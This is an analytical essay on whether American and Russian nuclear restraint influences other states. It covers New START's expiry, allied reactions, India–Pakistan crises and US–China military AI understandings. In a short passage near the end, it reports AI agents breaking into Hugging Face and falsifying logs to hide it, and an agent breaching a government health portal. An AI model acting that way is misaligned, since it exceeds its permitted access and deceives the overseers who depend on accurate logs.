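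Christopher Ford, who had represented the United States on non-proliferation under President George W. Bush, thought the effort had achieved almost nothing. In *The Incoherence of "Disarmament versus Nonproliferation"* (2013), he argued that Iran and North Korea had brought the new sanctions on themselves through secret facilities, enrichment and tests. Developing countries hadn't changed their positions on the NPT, and some were getting worse. In 2012 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, had unanimously backed Iran's reading of its rights under the treaty.

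Supporters of the linkage argument could point to the NPT review conference of May 2010, which agreed on a final document after the previous conference had failed. Ford was not persuaded, citing Harald Müller, who favoured disarmament but had written that American concessions on the Middle East, rather than on disarmament, produced the agreement. The document didn't mention Iran's enrichment programme, and Ford suspected that delegates had left it out to preserve the good atmosphere.

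He is persuasive about the conference but less so about sanctions. Iran's behaviour explains why Western governments wanted them, but not why Russia and China agreed. In June 2010, two months after Obama and President Medvedev signed New START, both countries voted for the Security Council's toughest sanctions on Iran up to that point, and Russia then cancelled the sale of an air defence system to Iran. Better relations with Washington probably helped. Yet Brazil and Turkey, states without nuclear weapons that might have been expected to respond to Obama's new policy, voted against the sanctions. They had just negotiated their own fuel deal with Iran. So the improved relations seem to have helped joint enforcement more than the appeal to fairness.

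Ford also observed that the United States had cut its forces by more than three-quarters since the Cold War, while India, Pakistan and North Korea became nuclear powers and Iran advanced its nuclear programme. He said that correlation needn't mean causation. The caveat is warranted because most of those programmes were under way before the cuts.

### Do cuts frighten allies?

Other critics expect American cuts to push allies that rely on extended deterrence towards nuclear weapons of their own. South Korea is a good test of this, since the United States once kept nuclear weapons there and then removed them all.

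In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, largely so that Gorbachev would secure Soviet ones before the union collapsed. Gorbachev responded in kind within days. The American withdrawal included South Korea, whose president announced in December that no nuclear weapons remained in the country. South Korea didn't seek a bomb in response, and the two Koreas agreed that neither would have nuclear weapons. North Korea had long demanded an American withdrawal, and in January 1992 it signed the agreement on nuclear inspections that it had put off for years.

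This is one of the best examples of positive spillover from a superpower initiative, but the effect didn't last. Inspectors soon found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, and in March 1993 the country announced that it would leave the NPT. The improvement in superpower relations that led the United States to remove its nuclear weapons from the South had also recently ended Soviet protection of the North, which gave the North another reason to want nuclear weapons.

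Japan is a smaller test case. In its 2010 review, the United States decided to retire a nuclear cruise missile that some Japanese officials had valued, and Tokyo started regular talks with Washington on extended deterrence instead of looking for a substitute. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, suggested in January 2023 that his country might build a bomb, but he was worried about North Korea's growing stockpile, and the American one had been almost stable for years. Washington offered closer consultation on nuclear planning that April, and Seoul reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. Both cases fit Knopf's finding that allies care more about consultation than about warhead numbers, though nobody has tested it with a cut to a few hundred warheads.

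### Thomson's own evidence

Thomson cited two recent successes as evidence that great powers can make progress. The first was a statement on 3 January 2022 by the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. They called avoiding war between nuclear-armed states and reducing strategic risks their foremost responsibilities, and affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Thomson said his own organisation had led outside groups' efforts to secure the statement, so he wasn't a neutral judge of its importance.

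Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Putin raised the readiness of his nuclear forces. Russia could say that it hadn't started a nuclear war, and the statement didn't forbid a conventional one. But the leaders had also said that nuclear weapons should serve defensive purposes and deter aggression, and Putin was now using them to stop other countries from helping the victim of an invasion.

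There is also little sign that other states followed. In September 2022 North Korea passed a law allowing it to use nuclear weapons first. India and Pakistan kept enlarging their arsenals. The NPT review conference ended without agreement in August 2022 because Russia objected to wording about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which its troops had occupied. Even the signatories interpreted the sentence loosely, so it was unlikely to restrain governments that hadn't signed it.

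Thomson's second example was autumn 2022, when, by his account, pressure from the United States, China and India made Putin draw back from nuclear threats. The public record partly fits this account. On 21 September Putin said Russia would use all available means to defend its territory and that he wasn't bluffing. American officials warned of catastrophic consequences. On 26 October India's defence minister told his Russian counterpart that neither side should resort to nuclear weapons. The next day Putin said Russia saw no political or military sense in a nuclear strike on Ukraine.

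Xi Jinping's best-known public objection came only on 4 November, too late to have prompted that remark, though he may have objected in private earlier. Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, said in 2025 that he had reason to believe China had told Russia not to use nuclear weapons. Putin also had military reasons for caution. One or two small nuclear weapons would have done little to save his positions in southern Ukraine and might have brought American forces into the war.

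The pressure may well have worked, but India's part in it ran in the opposite direction to the cascade claim, and the effect was temporary. Russia has since prepared to station nuclear weapons in Belarus, and *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that a storage site there appears nearly complete.

### The end of New START

If American and Russian restraint lowers risk elsewhere, losing it should raise that risk. New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) notes that the two governments had used their only permitted extension in 2021 and that Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the central limits for one year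 after the treaty expired.

Trump didn't take up the offer, according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The Russian ministry complained that it had received no formal reply. IANS's *Nuclear arms control pact ends today, Russia signals freedom to act* reported that the ministry said both countries were now free of every obligation under the treaty and could choose their next steps. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without an agreed limit for the first time in decades.

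Washington's main explanation was China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said the day before that true arms control was impossible without China (Kimball, 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*). On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that one era of arms control had ended and that he hoped a new one was beginning. He accused China of exploiting American and Russian restraint to expand its arsenal at a historic pace (Citizen Digital, *US says new nuclear deal should include China*) and of testing nuclear explosives in secret. Beijing repeated that it had no plans to join the negotiations (Arab News, 2026, *US says new nuclear deal should include China*).

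DiNanno was in effect claiming that limits on American and Russian weapons had raised risk elsewhere. The timing partly supports this, since China's stockpile grew from about 240 to 620 warheads during New START. The treaty also made it harder for the United States to respond by deploying more warheads. But even if the limits made expansion safer for China, they don't explain why it wanted to expand.

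The latest worldwide estimates describe January 2026, the month before New START expired, so it is too early to see how the expiry has affected arsenals. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number of usable warheads in the world rose for the ninth year running in 2025, while the treaty was still in force. Part of the latest rise comes from a new assessment of Russia's forces, so the increase in real warheads may be smaller. The same paper counts 42 countries that are giving nuclear weapons a larger role in their defence. Britain raised its warhead ceiling in March 2021, a few weeks after Washington and Moscow had extended New START. The treaty did not prevent these changes, so its absence is not a very good explanation for similar ones later.

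France announced in early 2026 that it would enlarge its nuclear arsenal and stop publishing its size. It had more pressing reasons than the recent expiry of New START, above all the war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection. The French Foreign Ministry's *Expiry of the New START Treaty* (2026) blamed Russia for the treaty's collapse and called for more arms control between the two largest nuclear powers, but it didn't claim that France now needed more warheads.

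Secrecy about stockpiles, at least, does seem to spread. The United States stopped publishing its total in 2019, though it later resumed for a time. Britain stopped giving figures in 2021, and France has now done the same. The United States and Britain had become more open in 2010, when Britain disclosed its maximum stockpile three weeks after the United States revealed the size of its own. This timing suggests that governments may follow one another, though each could point to worsening relations with Russia as a reason for its later secrecy.

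The NPT review conference due in the spring of 2026 was the first since New START expired. Before it, Arms Control Association's *Joint Statement from High-Ranking Former Officials and Nuclear Experts Across the Globe* argued that new talks between Washington and Moscow would show the rest of the world that they took disarmament seriously. These conferences are a poor test of this linkage argument, because those of 2015 and 2022 both failed while New START was in force, the first over the Middle East and the second over Ukraine. A third failure would therefore be little evidence of the expiry's effect, and a success would most likely depend on the usual regional disputes.

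### Three presidents in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. Thomson had argued three years earlier that agreement among China, Russia and the United States would change the nuclear outlook for everybody. The declaration the three leaders signed had very little substance. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces its four points, the first three of which concern United Nations reform, petroleum products and the limits of international courts. In the last, they repeat that a nuclear war cannot be won and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

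The "peace declaration" released by Trump, Xi and Putin has no numbers, dates or procedures. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. The January 2022 statement mentioned a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal, but the declaration does not. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) describes this omission as a step backwards.

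The day after the summit, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect a formal arms control dialogue, either with the United States alone or among all three countries. He added that the leaders' meeting might bring a detailed discussion closer (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026). Five days later, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said the three foreign ministries would keep working on what the presidents had discussed and might return to nuclear risks (Life.ru, *Ушаков*, 2026).

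More encouragingly, Xi didn't repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). He may just have wanted a pleasant meeting. That morning Trump had told Fox News that the Chinese were asking him to give up 2,000 warheads, which he said would be hard. That cut would leave the United States with about 1,700, still almost three times as many as China.

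China's demand is a kind of linkage argument, because it makes Chinese restraint depend on American and Russian cuts. It is hard to know how seriously to take the demand. The two larger arsenals together outnumbered China's by roughly 290 to 1 in 1986, 43 to 1 in 2010 and 13 to 1 in 2026. China kept its position as the ratio fell, so inequality probably isn't its only objection. But Beijing has never said exactly what ratio would be low enough, and no American government has offered a cut large enough to test the demand.

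More modest measures might work sooner. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests that the three governments could agree to warn each other before missile launches. The United States and the Soviet Union signed such an agreement in 1988, as did Russia and China in 2009. A voluntary code of 2002 extended similar notices to many other countries, including India from 2016. China has also warned the United States about two test launches into the Pacific, though no treaty required it. This practice did spread beyond the superpowers, and it could spread further because giving notice requires almost nothing of a government.

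The council also proposes that all three observe the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China could easily accept this limit because it is unlikely to build more than that, so the limit would do little to slow its expansion. Britain and France could join these measures, but European governments fear that Trump might make concessions on Ukraine in exchange for Russian cooperation. If he did, an agreement meant to reduce nuclear risk could make some American allies feel less safe.

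### The four questions

The deep American and Russian cuts came before most of China's growth and before the smaller British and French cuts. The American and Russian cuts can't have caused the Indian, Pakistani, Israeli or North Korean programmes, which all began earlier. Only decisions taken since February 2026 clearly came after the end of New START, and many of the changes that people blame on its expiry began years earlier.

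Some governments responded to particular superpower policies that concerned them. The two Koreas acted after the United States withdrew its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991, the members of the NPT tied its extension to a test ban, and Indonesia stopped waiting for the US Senate to approve the test ban treaty. There is no comparable evidence that a government reduced its arsenal because the American and Russian warhead totals had fallen.

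Other causes explain most of these arsenals at least as well as the American and Russian cuts do. Britain and France reduced their arsenals because the Soviet threat faded, and their recent plans to build more are a response to the renewed threat from Russia. Local rivalries explain much of the growth in Asia. The case for a superpower effect is stronger in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, where Washington and Moscow wanted the same result and both had something to offer or withhold.

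The cuts affected every nuclear-armed state to some degree, so a clean comparison is impossible. The closest available is between Britain and France, whose main adversary cut its arsenal heavily, and India and Pakistan, whose main adversaries did not. Between 1986 and 2010, the combined British and French total fell from 705 warheads to 525, while the combined Indian and Pakistani total rose from zero to about 150.

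## Crises between India and Pakistan

India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within three weeks. The United States and Russia had by then been cutting their arsenals for about a decade. India and Pakistan had already fought three wars, mostly over Kashmir, which both claim and each partly controls. After the tests they fought or came close to war in 1999, 2001–02, 2019 and 2025. Relations among the powerful states were good in some of those years and bad in others, so the crises are a rough test of whether good relations among those states make a smaller rivalry easier to manage.

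### Why both countries tested in 1998

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested again in 1998. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee explained the 1998 tests in a letter to President Clinton, citing a nuclear-armed neighbour, plainly China, that had attacked India in 1962 and helped Pakistan towards the bomb. The Defense.info opinion article *China’s Role in the India–Pakistan Nuclear Dynamic* also calls the rivalry triangular in origin and says China has escaped blame for spreading nuclear weapons to the region.

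China helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons program, though people disagree about when the help stopped. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the usual American view is that it largely ended once China accepted international nuclear controls. Shyam Saran, who chaired India's National Security Advisory Board, said in April 2013 that the help was continuing. Either way, China's actions do not explain the date of the tests well. China had been a nuclear power since 1964, had stopped testing in 1996, and had signed two agreements with India in the 1990s to keep the peace along their border.

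Domestic politics better explains the date of India's 1998 nuclear tests. Vajpayee's Hindu nationalist party, the BJP, had campaigned on a promise to acquire nuclear weapons, and his government tested them within two months of taking office. A Congress government had also prepared a test in 1995, but dropped it after American satellites detected the work.

Negotiations on a complete nuclear test ban also gave India a deadline for testing. India rejected the treaty in 1996 because it set no date for the nuclear powers to disarm. The final text still made India one of 44 states that must ratify before the ban takes effect, and it allowed for a conference in 1999 to press any that had not ratified. Some Indian officials wanted to test before the pressure grew. Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, defended the 1998 tests in an article called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". The core states'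 restraint on testing therefore probably led India to test sooner, when those states tried to extend it to a country that had tested only once. That restraint may also have limited later testing, because India and Pakistan both declared a moratorium after 1998 and neither has tested since.

Clinton offered Pakistan aid and aircraft if it did not test nuclear weapons, but its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, decided he had to match India's tests. The core states, which were on fairly good terms at the time, then tried joint enforcement. In June 1998 the Security Council unanimously called on both countries to end their nuclear weapons programmes. Neither did, and the United States began easing its sanctions within months.

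### Four crises compared

| | 1999 (Kargil) | 2001–02 | 2019 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each side did | Pakistani forces seized heights on India's side of Kashmir. India retook many of them without crossing the line that divides the territory. | After militants attacked its parliament, India massed its army on the border. Pakistan did the same. | After a bombing in Kashmir, India bombed a site inside Pakistan. Pakistan struck back and shot down an Indian jet. | After a massacre in Kashmir, the two exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire for four days. |
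| Relations among the core states | Bad, because of NATO's war over Kosovo | Good, after the attacks of 11 September | Bad | Bad |
| Outside powers most involved | United States | United States, Britain, Russia | United States, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | United States, Saudi Arabia, Iran, United Arab Emirates, Britain |
| Did they pull the same way? | Yes, towards a Pakistani withdrawal | Yes | Broadly, after Washington first backed India | Towards a ceasefire, yes |
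| Main sources of arms | India: Russia. Pakistan: China, and earlier the United States. | Much as in 1999 | India: Russia, France, Israel. Pakistan: China, United States. | India: Russia, France, Israel. Pakistan: China, Turkey. |
| How it stopped | Sharif agreed in Washington to withdraw. | Pakistan promised to curb militants, and India stood down after ten months. | Pakistan returned a captured pilot. | The two armies agreed a ceasefire by hotline after American calls. |

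The outside powers cooperated over these crises even when their own relations were bad. In May 1999, as the fighting at Kargil began, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war, which had infuriated Russia. Yet China gave Pakistan no support for staying in Kargil. According to the Pakistani political scientist Moeed Yusuf, in *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments*, the United States and other major powers ignored Pakistan's attempts to use the risk of war as leverage, and treated its withdrawal as the most realistic way to end the crisis.

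US-Russian relations were much better in 2002. Presidents Bush and Putin signed an arms treaty that May, the same month India and Pakistan came closest to war. The standoff ended without war, so good relations may have helped. But Washington's influence over Pakistan came largely from the war in Afghanistan, where it needed Pakistani help and offered a great deal in return. Pakistan also had influence over Washington. Yusuf describes how it harmed the American campaign by moving troops from the Afghan border to face India.

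In 2019 the United States was slower to urge restraint. According to ISAS (2025), a research institute in Singapore, the secretary of state and the national security adviser at first supported India's "right to self-defence" without asking it to hold back. They began urging restraint when American officials began to fear nuclear escalation.

Since 2016 India has used more force each time it has struck Pakistan. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* traces the escalation from a mobilisation in 2001 to raids across the Line of Control in 2016, an airstrike on undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019, and much wider attacks in 2025. Over the same period, relations between the United States and China worsened and Washington moved closer to India, which may have made Indian governments bolder. But accurate missiles, cheap drones and voters who expected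 retaliation explain the trend at least as well.

India and Pakistan already had opposing great-power patrons in their 1971 war, when the Soviet Union supported India and the United States and China supported Pakistan. Kempkey and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that this is now happening for the first time. The present division is also not clear-cut. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), India fired French missiles, Israeli drones and a cruise missile developed with Russia, while Pakistan used Turkish drones and Chinese fighters and air defences. The United States, supposedly India's patron, supplied few of these weapons and mediated between the two. If Washington and Beijing agreed to stop arming South Asia, Pakistan would lose its main supplier, but India would still have Russia, France and Israel.

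### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine places that it called terrorist infrastructure and avoided Pakistani military targets. Pakistan apparently shot down several Indian aircraft. After two nights of drone attacks, India hit at least eleven Pakistani military sites on the night of 9–10 May. Pakistan fired conventionally armed short-range ballistic missiles at India for the first time.

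*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) calls the crisis the most severe confrontation since the 1971 war. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) calls it the worst violence since Kargil. Around a thousand soldiers were killed in Kargil, compared with fewer than 200 deaths in 2025, but the 2025 attacks reached much deeper into both countries.

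American policy changed quickly. On 8 May Vice President JD Vance said the conflict was "fundamentally none of our business", although Secretary of State Marco Rubio was already phoning both governments. The next evening, Indian time, Vance phoned Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi to warn of dramatic escalation. ISAS's *The United States' Role in the Recent India-Pakistan Crisis* links the growing American fear of nuclear war to India's strike near the headquarters that runs Pakistan's nuclear forces. *Four Days in May* points out that Vance phoned Modi before that strike, so something else must have alarmed Washington first, perhaps signs that Pakistan was preparing missiles.

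India and Pakistan give different accounts of the American role in their ceasefire. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said the two militaries had arranged it directly, at Pakistan's request, and that Modi had told President Trump there had been no American mediation and no talk of a trade deal, according to DW. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, thanked Trump for his "leadership and proactive role", and also thanked Vance and Rubio, according to the Lowy Institute's *India-Pakistan Ceasefire*. Trump said he had helped broker the ceasefire by using trade as leverage, according to The Wire's *US Mediation in India-Pak Conflict Could Be a Double-Edged Sword*.

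McClafferty's timeline supports both India's account, that Pakistan asked for the ceasefire, and Pakistan's, that the Americans helped to bring it about. On the morning of 10 May, Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief. Pakistan agreed to seek a ceasefire, either in that call or in one soon afterwards between Rubio and its foreign minister. An Indian newspaper reported that when Rubio passed this on, India's foreign minister replied that the proposal would have to come over the military hotline. Pakistan's director of military operations had already tried to ring his Indian counterpart, who was in a meeting. The two officers spoke that afternoon and agreed to stop fighting at five o'clock, Indian time.

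Accounts differ on what would have happened without American diplomacy. India maintains that it had made its point and was ready to stop. Trump said in his 2026 State of the Union address that the conflict "would have been a nuclear war". *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) grants that his claim has some merit. The Stimson Center paper supports a more modest claim, that American diplomacy mattered a lot in the final hours and that no other mediator was as effective. It also concludes that nuclear war was not imminent and that the two sides made fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises.

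### Bargaining through Washington

Yusuf's book explains these crises with a theory he calls brokered bargaining. The usual theories of nuclear crises involve two states that each try to frighten the other into backing down. Yusuf, who later became Pakistan's national security adviser, adds a third, the world's most powerful state. It steps in because it fears nuclear war, and it puts ending the crisis ahead of its other aims in the region. Each rival then shows resolve to its enemy and prudence to the third party, which could turn the outcome decisively against it. The third party offers rewards and makes threats until both rivals step back.

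On this account, India kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control at Kargil to retain international goodwill, and this restraint got Washington to press Pakistan on India's behalf. In 2001–02 the United States vouched for Pakistan's promises to control militants and gave India more to lose by attacking. After gunmen from Pakistan killed more than 160 people in Mumbai in 2008, India relied almost entirely on American pressure and did not strike.

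The theory also fits 2025 fairly well, though India denies the third party's role. *Brokering Peace in Nuclear South Asia*, a review of the book in South Asian Voices, notes a similar discrepancy in 2001–02, when India worked to involve the United States despite its stated opposition to mediation.

Mediation has dangers of its own. A government that expects others to restrain it, or to restrain its enemy, may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Yusuf calls this the moral hazard problem. Suppose that a limited strike would gain a government *g*, that it has a probability *p* of leading to a disastrous war with loss *L*, and that outside powers would prevent that war with probability *m*. The strike looks worthwhile if

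*g* > (1 − *m*) × *p* × *L*

With invented values of *g* = 1, *p* = 5% and *L* = 50, the expected loss without mediators is 2.5, so the government holds back. If it thinks mediators will succeed 80% of the time, the expected loss falls to 0.5 and it strikes. If the government is right about the mediators, each strike carries a 1% chance of disaster instead of 5%. Mediation would still make war less likely overall unless it made strikes more than five times as frequent.

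It is hard to tell how strong this effect has been. India's growing use of force is consistent with it. But McClafferty interviewed 30 experts and former officials from both countries and concluded that both sides believed they could control escalation themselves. If so, they would have taken many of the same risks without expecting a mediator to step in. A mediator can also make such risks less tempting by refusing to reward whichever side started the crisis, as Washington did at Kargil.

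A signal meant for one audience can mislead another. On 10 May 2025, reports spread that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, and the defence minister denied it within hours. A report like that might prompt American diplomats to intervene, but it might also convince India that Pakistan was preparing to use nuclear weapons.

Outside help can also displace direct talks. During the Kargil crisis, India and Pakistan had a secret channel. The South Asian Voices review reports that the channel broke down at about the time the United States assured India that Pakistan would withdraw completely, and that many Pakistanis suspect a connection. India wanted that withdrawal, so the assurance gave it less reason to bargain.

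For the cascade claim, the theory's most important condition is that other strong powers go along with the United States. They have done so whether relations were good or bad, because none of them wants a nuclear war in South Asia. But Stephen Cohen of the Brookings Institution, in a comment on Yusuf's book, asked whether an American tilt to one side would cause brokered bargaining to break down. If India came to see China as Pakistan's ally in war, and Pakistan saw the United States as India's, neither rival would have a mediator it trusted. Preventing this is a good reason to improve relations among the core states, but it would preserve an existing restraint rather than make the rivalry itself less dangerous.

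### From Washington to Islamabad

Restraint could also reach South Asia more slowly, through the chain Einhorn and Sidhu describe. The experts in their project, who came from the United States, China, India and Pakistan, thought that American and Chinese restraint might be necessary for some kinds of Indian and Pakistani restraint, but they did not claim it would be sufficient. Each link in the chain requires a different step.

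The group proposed that the United States should not try to neutralise China's nuclear deterrent and that China should not seek as many weapons as the United States. To let China check American compliance, the group suggested Chinese visits to American missile-defence sites. China would then have to build fewer weapons than it had planned. Since Einhorn and Sidhu published these ideas in 2017, China has instead more than doubled its arsenal, and in 2025 Trump ordered a much larger missile-defence system.

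A deal made for American purposes might cover the wrong weapons to reduce risk between China and India. Washington cares most about missiles that can reach American cities. India has at least as much reason to worry about shorter-range missiles that can reach Delhi, the Chinese army on its border, and China's help to Pakistan. China would have to limit some of those as well before India had much reason to respond. The group's proposals for China and India were modest, including notice of ballistic missile tests and talks on maritime security and disaster relief.

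If China became less threatening, India could build fewer of the long-range missiles that reach Beijing, but Pakistan would gain little because India's older, shorter-range missiles already cover all of Pakistan. Pakistan built small battlefield nuclear weapons to stop an invasion by India's larger army. It would have reason to limit those weapons only if India restrained that army or the conventional missiles it used in 2025.

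These states' relationships may be better described as two overlapping triangles than as a chain. The Diplomat's *Triangles of Instability* (2020) describes one triangle of India, Pakistan and China and another of China, the United States and Russia. The triangles include Russia, which Einhorn and Sidhu left out to keep their project manageable, and China's direct tie to Pakistan. APLN's *The Nuclear Chain Binding China, India, and Pakistan in a Tight Embrace* argues that arms control designed for two countries can't regulate such an arrangement, since a limit that suits one pair may leave a third state exposed.

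Relations between the United States and China also affect Pakistan more directly. To counterbalance China, the United States has helped India get conventional arms and sensitive technology, and Pakistan fears a stronger India. If the United States and China got on better, the United States would have less reason to strengthen India, and Pakistan would feel safer even if China did not disarm. India, though, might feel abandoned and build more weapons itself. Neither outcome would address the militant attacks that set off the crises of 2001–02, 2019 and 2025.

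### What India and Pakistan built themselves

In 1985 the leaders of India and Pakistan informally promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, after reports that India was considering an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant. They made the promise formal in December 1988. Since 1992 the two countries have exchanged lists of those facilities every January, even in 2002, when their armies faced each other across the border. The United States and the Soviet Union never made such a pledge, so India and Pakistan can't have copied it from them. Einhorn and Sidhu's group proposed extending it to China and the United States, which would spread a restraint from weaker nuclear states to stronger ones.

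Other measures look much more like American–Soviet ones. The hotline between the two directors of military operations dates from 1971, eight years after the superpowers set up theirs. A 2005 agreement requires at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests, and the superpowers had agreed to give notice of launches in 1988. India and Pakistan agreed in 2007 to tell each other about nuclear accidents, as Washington and Moscow had in 1971. American researchers promoted Cold War methods in South Asia during the 1990s, so some borrowing is likely. But the motive was local. Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif first promised to give notice of missile tests when they met at Lahore in February 1999, nine months after both countries had tested nuclear weapons and while Pakistani troops were already moving into Kargil.

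The hotline and the 1988 pledge both survived the fighting of 2025, and the governments exchanged their lists of nuclear facilities again in January 2026. McClafferty thinks both measures helped to contain the crisis but have clear limits. The two sides can use the hotline to settle the terms of a ceasefire only after their political leaders have decided they want one, and each side suspects the other of using it to deceive. The pledge covers the nuclear facilities each side declares, but not every airbase with aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. India could therefore keep its pledge and still hit Nur Khan airbase, which is within a few kilometres of the offices that plan Pakistan's nuclear operations.

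The missile-test agreement has a similar gap, because it leaves out cruise missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally fired one into Pakistan, where it landed without killing anyone. Pakistan could have mistaken the same accident for an attack during the fighting in May 2025.

Other arrangements fared worse. On 23 April 2025, India suspended the 1960 treaty on sharing the rivers of the Indus basin, and the ceasefire didn't restore it. Pakistan said any attempt to divert the water would be an act of war, and claimed the right to suspend all its agreements with India. There is no public sign that either country has left the agreements on missile tests or nuclear accidents. Each government told its citizens that it had won, and several of McClafferty's interviewees worried that in the next crisis leaders would feel obliged to match or exceed their previous response. Pervaiz (2026), in *One Year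 After Pahalgam*, also treats the two countries' different accounts of May 2025 as a source of future risk.

### The four questions

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, after the American and Russian cuts and the test-ban negotiations, but both countries' weapons programmes were much older. Their 1988 pledge grew out of an informal promise made in 1985, before the superpowers had agreed on any reductions, so the second thaw between the superpowers can't have started it.

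Vajpayee cited China to justify India's 1998 nuclear tests, and Indian officials objected to the terms of the test ban. During the crises, Indian and Pakistani leaders listened to the United States because it could reward or punish them. No one has produced good evidence that better or worse relations among the core states changed how these leaders acted.

Other causes explain most of what happened. Pakistan conducted its tests because it feared India, and militant attacks and public anger explain the timing of three of the four crises. American influence in 2002 came more from the war in Afghanistan than from friendship with Russia or China.

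China and India are a useful comparison because they are nuclear-armed neighbours with a disputed border and no regular American mediator. When their troops clashed in 2020, more than twenty soldiers died, mostly from blows, falls and cold, but nobody fired a gun in the fight. The two countries limited the clash through their own 1996 agreement not to use firearms near the line between them, while relations between the United States and China were getting worse.

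## Military AI and the United States–China understandings

China and India kept guns out of their 2020 border clash with a simple rule that each army could see the other obeying. Rules for military AI, the software that helps armed forces find targets, steer weapons and plan operations, are harder to write and much harder to check. Even so, the United States and China have begun to agree on some. In 2024 their presidents said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a much broader understanding about major military operations. It is too new to have had much influence on other states, but governments have debated similar rules since 2023, and their record gives some idea of which states follow the lead of others.

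### Nuclear decisions and an incident channel

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments included the point about nuclear weapons in their accounts of the meeting, so both almost certainly accepted it.

The agreement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a strike in response, a human would still have made the decision. Agreeing was also easy for both leaders, since few rulers want to give up personal control of nuclear weapons. China was making a promise similar to one the United States, Britain and France had made in 2022.

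In September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Their militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

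Recent accidents had made such a channel look useful. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other.

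The American broadcaster VOA asked several specialists how it might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need a way to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

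A warning could fail at any of these steps. Suppose each of four steps succeeds 80% of the time: a company notices an incident, the company reports it, its government judges it serious enough to share, and the government agrees to share it. The other government would hear about only 41% of incidents (0.8⁴). These numbers are invented, but 80% may be too high for the first step, because the agents at Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

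The channel would also leave out other states harmed by such accidents. Australia said later that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The channel could make a similar accident less likely to start a crisis between Washington and Beijing, but Australia would get no warning through it.

In their September announcements, the two governments also described their agreement differently. President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said both countries had agreed to use it, according to the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. The name hardly matters, but an American report of an agreement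 may overstate what China has accepted.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, just before their meeting with Vladimir Putin. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both presidents agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

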